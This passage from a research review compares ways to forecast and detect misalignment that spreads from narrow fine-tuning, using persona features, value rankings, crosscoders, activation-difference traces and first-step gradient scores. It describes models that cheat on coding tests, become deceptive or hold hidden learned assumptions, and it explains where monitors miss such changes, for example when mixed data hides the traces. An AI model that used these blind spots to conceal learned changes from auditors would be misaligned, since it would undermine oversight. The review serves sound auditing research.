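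Part of this agreement may come from the data, because all the DPO models were trained on the same preference pairs, and all the supervised fine-tuning models on the same generated answers. Any quirks in a dataset would therefore appear in every matrix for that training method. The difference between the methods may also come partly from their datasets. This dependence on the data isn't a drawback for someone who wants to know what a particular dataset will do.

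AlignmentForecastBench's results on transfer between models are less encouraging. The frontier models did better when shown how weaker models changed on the same data, but they still did worse than the regression, which wasn't given those results. The studies' findings may differ because one ranks effects averaged over many scenarios, while the other uses yes-or-no questions, where a small difference near the floor can reverse the answer.

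### Olmo's values and the confound of refusal

The third study, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels, 2026), measured how Olmo-3-7B-Instruct ranks 265 values, such as playfulness and sensitivity to mental health, at each stage after pretraining. Each of the test's 43,960 requests brings two values into conflict, and the ranking is based on which value the model's answers favour. Values related to safety rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell during DPO. Reinforcement learning changed the ranking little, perhaps because it rewarded only answers that could be checked.

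To predict these changes, the researchers adapted the projection difference by using a vector for each value instead of a persona vector. For DPO, they compared the preferred answer with the rejected one instead of with the model's own. Values with higher scores should rise more, or fall less, than the others. They warn that a positive score alone does not mean a value will rise, because value vectors may share a component that almost any dataset would match. They also tried gradients and text embeddings in place of activations.

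Most of the predictions were better than chance. In the team's earlier short paper, *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, the predicted and actual changes during DPO had a rank correlation of 0.74. But most of that change came from Olmo refusing fewer requests. For many safety values, the answers that express the value most strongly are refusals, so a model that refuses less scores lower on all of them. A method that detected only the fall in refusals could therefore appear to predict dozens of values.

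The researchers wrote a new test in which neither the requests nor the example answers led to refusals. The predictions still had some success, but the changes still correlated with how closely each value had been tied to refusal in the original test. The values seem to share a broader safety component, which fits the evidence that misaligned models change along a few common directions. In Llama, three datasets of harmful advice on different subjects pointed in almost the same direction among the values.

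The comparison with text embeddings is the most relevant to narrow fine-tuning. Embeddings generally worked better than activations for supervised fine-tuning, but they failed on a dataset of buggy code. Training on this dataset lowered some of Olmo's safety values, which the embeddings did not predict because they reflected only ordinary programming. Forecasts from activations correlated moderately with the actual changes. This is the clearest case in the three studies where internal information revealed something that a text measure missed. However, it involves only one dataset and one model, and embeddings are a cruder way to analyze text than the language models that Chen and colleagues used. A language model asked to look for harmful patterns might well have detected the bugs.

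Two DPO experiments show why the predictions can fail. In one, the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted a safer model, but Olmo became less safe. The researchers point out that even the preferred answers were much less safe than Olmo's own. At the first step of DPO, only the difference between the two answers affects the gradient, so Olmo's own answers probably became important later in training.

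In the other experiment, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 16,000 pairs. The swap leaves feature coverage unchanged and reverses the predicted change without altering its size. But the swapped data, which favoured refusals, changed Olmo's values more than the original data did, and more predictably. Olmo had already learned to be cautious in the previous stage, so strengthening that tendency was easier than reversing it.

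The researchers describe their results overall as "somewhat inconclusive" and suspect that their approximations are too simple.

### Comparing the three studies

The last column roughly measures how much the best forecasts leave unexplained. For the regression, it is the squared error as a share of the constant forecast's squared error. For the other two, it is one minus the squared rank correlation, so the figures are not directly comparable.

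| Study | What was new to the method | What it predicted | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Five stronger models and nine datasets | Whether a named failure would rise above a floor | 77% |
| Liu and colleagues | All the trained models, since the team fitted nothing to the matrices | The order of the effects between values | 80% |
| Sun and colleagues | The model after DPO, though the value vectors may share material with the test | The order of the changes in one model's values | 45% |

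The lowest figure comes from the easiest test, a single training run in which one tendency, refusal, accounts for most of the change. In the later, fuller study, the value vectors came from example answers written for the test itself, which may also have helped the forecasts. Liu and colleagues avoided this by computing their vectors from separate, generic examples.

None of the three studies predicts how large a change will be. The regression gives the probability of a rise but counts a 40-point jump the same as a rise barely above the floor. It also counts a fall, which is an improvement, as no change. The other two studies predict a ranking, so their correlations could be high even if every value moved in the same direction. Sun and colleagues note that their method could not have predicted how openly misaligned the Llama models became after training on harmful advice.

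## Comparing features before and after fine-tuning as a warning

Developers who forecast from training data have to guess how the model will change. Model diffing measures the change directly, but only after someone has fine-tuned the model. Developers therefore can't use it to decide whether to start training, though it could help them decide whether to release the fine-tuned model, or whether to continue after a short trial run.

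OpenAI's researchers first used diffing to explain a change they already knew about, and found the persona features that way. To serve as a warning, diffing has to reveal either a change that tests of the model's answers have missed or, after a brief training run, what a full run would do to the model.

### A feature that rises before the answers change

Wang and colleagues varied the share of flawed examples in a dataset of 6,000 and looked for an early warning of misalignment. GPT-4o became misaligned when 25 percent of the examples were subtly incorrect health advice, or when 75 percent were insecure code. But the toxic persona feature had already risen substantially at 5 percent in both domains, when the misalignment score was still zero. The satire features were less useful for detecting small amounts of flawed data.

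This warning came from models trained on fewer flawed examples, not from an earlier point in the misaligned models' training. The models trained on 300 flawed examples never became misaligned on this test. The rise was a warning if those examples did some harm that the 44 test prompts couldn't reveal, and otherwise a false alarm.

Other results from the same team suggest that the feature can detect harm that the main test misses. The feature also rose in the model that had learned to cheat on programming tests, which became more deceptive even though it scored zero on the main test. The team then retrained the misaligned insecure-code model on correct health advice. It gave almost no misaligned answers afterward, but the feature stayed above its original level, and the model was still more likely to write insecure code than one retrained on secure code.

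A better behavioural test, such as checking the model's code for vulnerabilities, might also have given developers a reason to look further. As the share of insecure code in the training data increased, the rate of vulnerabilities in the model's own code rose above normal before the rates of broader misbehaviour did.

Someone watching only the toxic persona feature would also miss some changes. OpenAI's "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which never learned to refuse harmful requests, had a misalignment score of 7 percent before any fine-tuning. About half of its misaligned answers recommended suicide to users with ordinary problems. Fine-tuning on harmless human-written data or on examples of cheating raised the score to as much as three times its original level. Yet the toxic persona feature was barely active in the models fine-tuned on human-written data.

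An auditor also has to know which features to watch. The activations on a single test prompt were enough to tell misaligned models from aligned ones, but prompts chosen to elicit misalignment worked better than ordinary instructions. To see what an auditor could find without such prompts, the team ranked features by how much their activations rose on 100 examples from each training set. The four strongest persona features ranked between 45th and 73rd. Of the other six features that control misalignment, one ranked 795th and two were outside the top 1,000. An auditor would have to read dozens of descriptions without knowing which features mattered, and Vetter and colleagues found, when they steered with such features, that the size of the rise is a poor guide to which ones matter.

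Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy. They knew which behaviour to look for, and a grader could recognise it without much sampling. The training was brief enough that an SAE of the original model remained usable, and narrow enough that misalignment was likely to be among the most prominent changes.

### Traces of the training topic in unrelated text

A search for unknown changes can start from the whole difference between two models instead of a chosen feature. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models on 10,000 random web texts before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference in the middle layer's activations:

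$$\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_x \big(\mathbf{h}^{\text{ft}}_j(x) - \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}_j(x)\big)$$

They interpreted this average by finding the words the model associates with it and by adding it to the fine-tuned model's activations as a steering vector. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". With steering, the model answered a request for a clean joke by promoting high-growth stocks.

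The method also worked on a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. The top words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Language models given thousands of such sequences could not identify the trait, so in this case it was much easier to detect in the trained model than in the data.

To measure how informative the traces are, the team gave them to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned in fine-tuning. The models had 1 to 32 billion parameters. A grader scored the answers from 1 to 5.

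| What GPT-5 could use | Models with a score of at least 2 | Models with a score of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Traces and five questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Traces only | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers and 50 questions to the models | 39% | 1% |

The traces clearly helped, but a score of 2 is not a warning of spillover, because for a misaligned model it required only identifying the training topic, such as medicine, or noticing that the advice was bad. A high score also required recognising the general misalignment. GPT-5 did this for the financial model, inferring that it also recommended extreme risks on other subjects. From the traces alone, GPT-5 reliably detected flawed training data or odd behaviour in only three of the six misaligned models. A developer normally knows the topic of its own training data, so the traces are probably more useful to an outside auditor.

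### Whether the traces depend on uniform data

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. Twenty of the 33 models had each learned false facts from synthetic documents about a single subject. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can lower its loss by keeping the idea of baking active all the time, even at the start of an unrelated text.

The team tested this by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along $\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}$ with the same part of the original model's activations. The loss on the training documents rose in all three models, so the trace had helped them predict those documents. On ordinary text the loss fell in two of the three, so the trace had made their predictions worse there. Replacing activations along almost any direction disrupted the third model, so its result for ordinary text was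 unclear.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 synthetic documents weakened them considerably. With equal amounts of each, GPT-5 no longer averaged above 2 in any setting. Mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially the smallest Llama model. General chat training left few or no traces.

This is a serious objection to using the traces as a warning, because real fine-tuning datasets are often mixtures. A model could learn a false belief or a bad habit from part of the data without any readable trace of it appearing in the average difference.

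The mixed-data experiment by Wang's team at OpenAI gives some reason for optimism, since the toxic persona feature became more active even when 95 percent of the examples were correct. But the team knew which feature to measure and used prompts likely to activate it, and the correct examples were on the same topic as the flawed ones. When researchers don't know which feature to look for, a much smaller share of correct examples may be enough to hide the change.

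### Looking for side effects without the training data

An auditor may have both versions of a model but no access to the data that separates them. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, designed a diffing method for this situation. MNEME uses a crosscoder, which is like an SAE that covers two models at once. It turns the activations of both models on the same text into a single list of feature strengths $\mathbf{z}$, then rebuilds each model's activations separately:

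$$\hat{\mathbf{a}} = W_{\text{base}}\,\mathbf{z}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{b}} = W_{\text{ft}}\,\mathbf{z}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ approximates the original model's activations, and $\hat{\mathbf{b}}$ approximates the fine-tuned model's. Each feature has one direction in each model, so the crosscoder can include features that only one of the models uses.

The team trained a crosscoder for each pair of models on about 200 million tokens of web text or chatbot conversations. It then estimated how much each feature contributes to each model's activations. A larger contribution after fine-tuning means training amplified the feature. A language model described the features and sorted the descriptions into categories. These categories were the predicted side effects.

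In the first test, researchers had made models forget hazardous knowledge of biology, which also damaged their performance in other subjects. MNEME identified 96 and 92 percent of the damaged subjects in two Llama models, while GPT-4o, guessing from the topic alone, identified fewer than half. The paper calls this measure accuracy, but it is only the share of damaged subjects that a method lists, so listing every subject would score 100 percent.

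The second test used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. After training on insecure code, the model gave harmful answers to about 4.7 percent of the test prompts. MNEME matched 68.2 percent of the known harmful behaviours to amplified features, according to the detailed results, although the paper's introduction gives 50 percent. GPT-4o's guesses matched 27.9 percent and random guesses 49.7 percent. Kassem and colleagues report perfect precision for MNEME, meaning no false alarms. But random guessing appears to have had perfect precision too, which would happen only if every behaviour in the test was a real side effect. If so, the test could not have detected false alarms.

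GPT-4o's guesses scored slightly higher than MNEME (94.1 percent versus 92.9 percent) for a Llama model whose safety had weakened after ordinary instruction training. They scored much lower (37.1 percent versus 82.2 percent) when the training data were ten examples that taught total obedience. Diffing seems most valuable when the side effect is hard to guess from a description of the training.

### Small changes that crosscoders miss

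Ordinary crosscoders are poorly suited to narrow fine-tuning. Only a limited number of features can be active on a given text, and training favours the ones that reduce the reconstruction error most, such as features that both models use all the time. The crosscoder tends to leave out a feature that fine-tuning has altered slightly, even if that feature changes the model's behaviour, because including it hardly reduces the error.

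Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by reserving 80 percent of the features for differences between the models. If $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are the two models' activations and $\mathbf{z}_\Delta$ contains the strengths of the reserved features, training adds the penalty

$$L_\Delta = \big\lVert (\mathbf{b} - \mathbf{a}) - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\,\mathbf{z}_\Delta \big\rVert^2$$

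The other 20 percent, which represent what the models share, cannot lower this penalty. The training text also includes answers to 200,000 general prompts, half written by each model. Both models process all the answers, which makes the effects of fine-tuning stand out more than web pages would. The method works without the fine-tuning data, although the team included it by default.

The team chose which features to inspect by comparing the length of each feature's direction in the two models. One length divided by the sum of both is 0.5 when the two models represent the feature equally strongly. The team then used steering to test the three highest-ranked features in each of ten fine-tuned models. In every model, at least one of the three affected the trained behaviour. With older crosscoder designs, this was true of six models at most.

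In the six models trained on harmful advice, the method found one feature for misalignment and another for refusing requests. Steering the original models towards the misalignment feature made them misbehave. The results were weaker for the model that expressed a love of cats. Steering the original model towards the feature for this trait made it talk about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

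Kassem and colleagues also checked for false alarms by comparing two identical copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The relative lengths stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and no feature affected behaviour the way the real ones did. This shows that the method does not report false differences between identical models. But an auditor must also tell harmful fine-tuning from harmless fine-tuning, which changes a model too. Comparing a model before and after training on correct medical advice would be a better test of this.

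False positives also occur within a single comparison. In most of the fine-tuned models, only the highest-ranked of the three features had a systematic effect on behaviour. The team considers this a low false-positive rate because steering can rule out the other two, but an auditor who used only the ranking would often be wrong about two of the three features.

### Comparing the answers instead

A cheaper alternative is to have a language model compare what the two models write. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, collected answers from both models to 1,000 real chatbot prompts. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and the method then grouped similar differences and summarised each group. They compared this with an SAE-based method that passes the answers through a third model and looks for features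 that appear more often in one model's answers.

Each method produced general statements about how the models differ, which the team checked on 500 new prompts. The two methods were about equally accurate, but the SAE method's statements often described surface details. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the language-model method found unethical, dangerous or harmful advice, while the SAE method found more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful actions. The statement about harmful advice identified the right model every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4 percent of the new prompts. The language-model method also found that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496.

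This baseline found the misalignment without anyone naming it in advance, which makes it a strong alternative to methods that need access to a model's internals. But the financial model was already openly misaligned. Both methods failed on a Gemma model that had learned to assume, without saying so, that the user was a woman. They reported shorter and more repetitive answers, which were real side effects, but the assumption rarely showed in them. Comparing the models' own activations might have revealed it. The SAE in this study belonged to the third model and was applied only to the text of the answers, so Kempf and colleagues have not shown that a language model can replace the kind of diffing OpenAI used.

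### Forecasting from the first training step

A feature found by diffing one model can help assess new data before anyone trains on it. The OpenAI team steered the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona and used the change in loss to tell incorrect advice from correct advice. The AUPRC was 0.82 for single examples and 0.91 for averages over 6,000 examples. If about two thirds of the datasets were incorrect, as in the team's main comparison, guessing would score about 0.67.

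Nadaf tried to forecast the effects of fine-tuning from its first step. For each test question $q_i$, he took a misaligned answer $a_i^+$ and an aligned answer $a_i^-$ of similar length. The margin is the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities:

$$M_i(\theta) = \log\frac{p_\theta(a_i^+ \mid q_i)}{p_\theta(a_i^- \mid q_i)}$$

A rise in the margin means the misaligned answer has become relatively more likely, even if the model never gives it. The margin is therefore a more sensitive measure than the number of misaligned answers.

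The optimiser Adam divides each weight's gradient by an estimate of its usual size. At the first step the only estimate is the gradient's own absolute value, so every weight moves by the same amount, up or down. For a dataset $D$ with loss $L_D$, the first step therefore has the direction $\mathbf{u}_D$, and its effect on the margin is $R_i$:

$$\mathbf{u}_D = -\operatorname{sign}(\nabla L_D(\theta_0)), \qquad R_i = \nabla M_i(\theta_0) \cdot \mathbf{u}_D$$

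A positive $R_i$ means that the step makes the misaligned answer relatively more likely. Computing it takes 64 training examples and no actual training.

Nadaf compared ordinary insecure code with the teaching version of the same code. In 69 percent of 75 groups of related questions, the first training step on the ordinary version raised the margin more than the first step on the teaching version did. The difference was small, about 7 percent of the rise that the two datasets had in common.

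The table lists the average cosine similarity between various training directions and the direction that raises the margin fastest. The values are all small because the model has so many weights.

| Direction | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| First step on insecure code with its requests and answers mismatched | 0.032 |
| First step on harmless chat | 0.024 |
| First step on insecure code | 0.019 |
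| First step on secure code | 0.018 |
| First step on the teaching version | 0.018 |
| Complete weight changes of three misaligned models | 0.003–0.004 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

This is direct evidence of false positives. Any threshold low enough to flag insecure code would also flag harmless chat, yet it would miss the complete weight changes of models that are misaligned. The score is informative only when used to compare two versions of the same content.

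Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on both versions of the insecure code and measured the margins at six points up to step 375, the end of one pass through the data. The correlation between $R_i$ and the actual change in a question group's margin was between 0.77 and 0.80. During training on insecure code, the average margin had risen by 37.4 at step 20 and by 39.5 at step 375. About 95 percent of the final change had therefore happened by step 20, so a brief run would be very informative if the margin were a good measure of risk.

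It works poorly for comparing these datasets, because the teaching version also raised the average margin, by 35.0 at step 375. First-step scores from one dataset predicted the changes from training on the other almost as well as they predicted the changes from training on the same dataset. The forecast therefore identifies questions that training on this kind of data will affect, but it doesn't show whether a particular dataset is dangerous. The judged answers did not rank the two datasets in the expected order either.

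The log-probability of misaligned answers can also rise sharply after harmless training. Training on a mixture of bad data from four domains raised it by 128.2, and training on a matched mixture of harmless data raised it by 115.2. Yet the misalignment rate was 26.9 percent after training on the bad data and 1.0 percent after training on the harmless data.

### Persona directions fixed before fine-tuning

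Nadaf also extracted persona directions from the same model. They may be better candidates for a warning, but his forecast does not use them. These directions separate a reckless speaker from a careful one when the model reads the same answer. For each domain, he extracted them from 288 differences in average activation, one for each combination of 12 questions and 24 layers. Most of what the domains share lies outside the directions he found for writing style.

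For the test of whether training needs these directions, he used separate versions of them for three layers. If the columns of $Q$ are the persona directions at a layer, each forward pass during fine-tuning replaced the activations $\mathbf{h}$ with

$$\mathbf{h} - QQ^\top\mathbf{h}$$

which removes everything that lies along those directions. Nadaf stopped doing this before he tested the model, so the results show what it had learned. None of the 2,100 answers from three runs was misaligned. Removing the same number of random directions instead left the misalignment rate at 27.5 percent, almost the same as the 27.7 percent after ordinary training.

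The directions also overlap with the direction for the model's ordinary assistant character, but removing only the parts that don't overlap still gave 0.0 percent. The model also stopped giving bad advice on its training topic, so Nadaf can't tell whether the intervention removed misalignment specifically or a more general ability to play a bad character.

Someone monitoring these persona directions might still miss part of the problem, since removing them from an already misaligned model eliminated only 36 percent of its misaligned answers. The monitor would also have to look at activations instead of weights, because the persona component made up only 0.3 percent of the weight change in a misaligned model. Preventing weight updates along the persona directions left the misalignment rate almost unchanged, at 26.6 percent compared with 26.7.

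Nadaf suggests tracking activations across checkpoints to see when the specifically harmful change appears. Doing this for secure and insecure code, with harmless chat as a further control, would test whether a short run can identify a dangerous dataset. The test would also need a more susceptible model, because Nadaf measured only Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with LoRA, which gave misaligned answers at most 5.2 percent of the time after training on insecure code.
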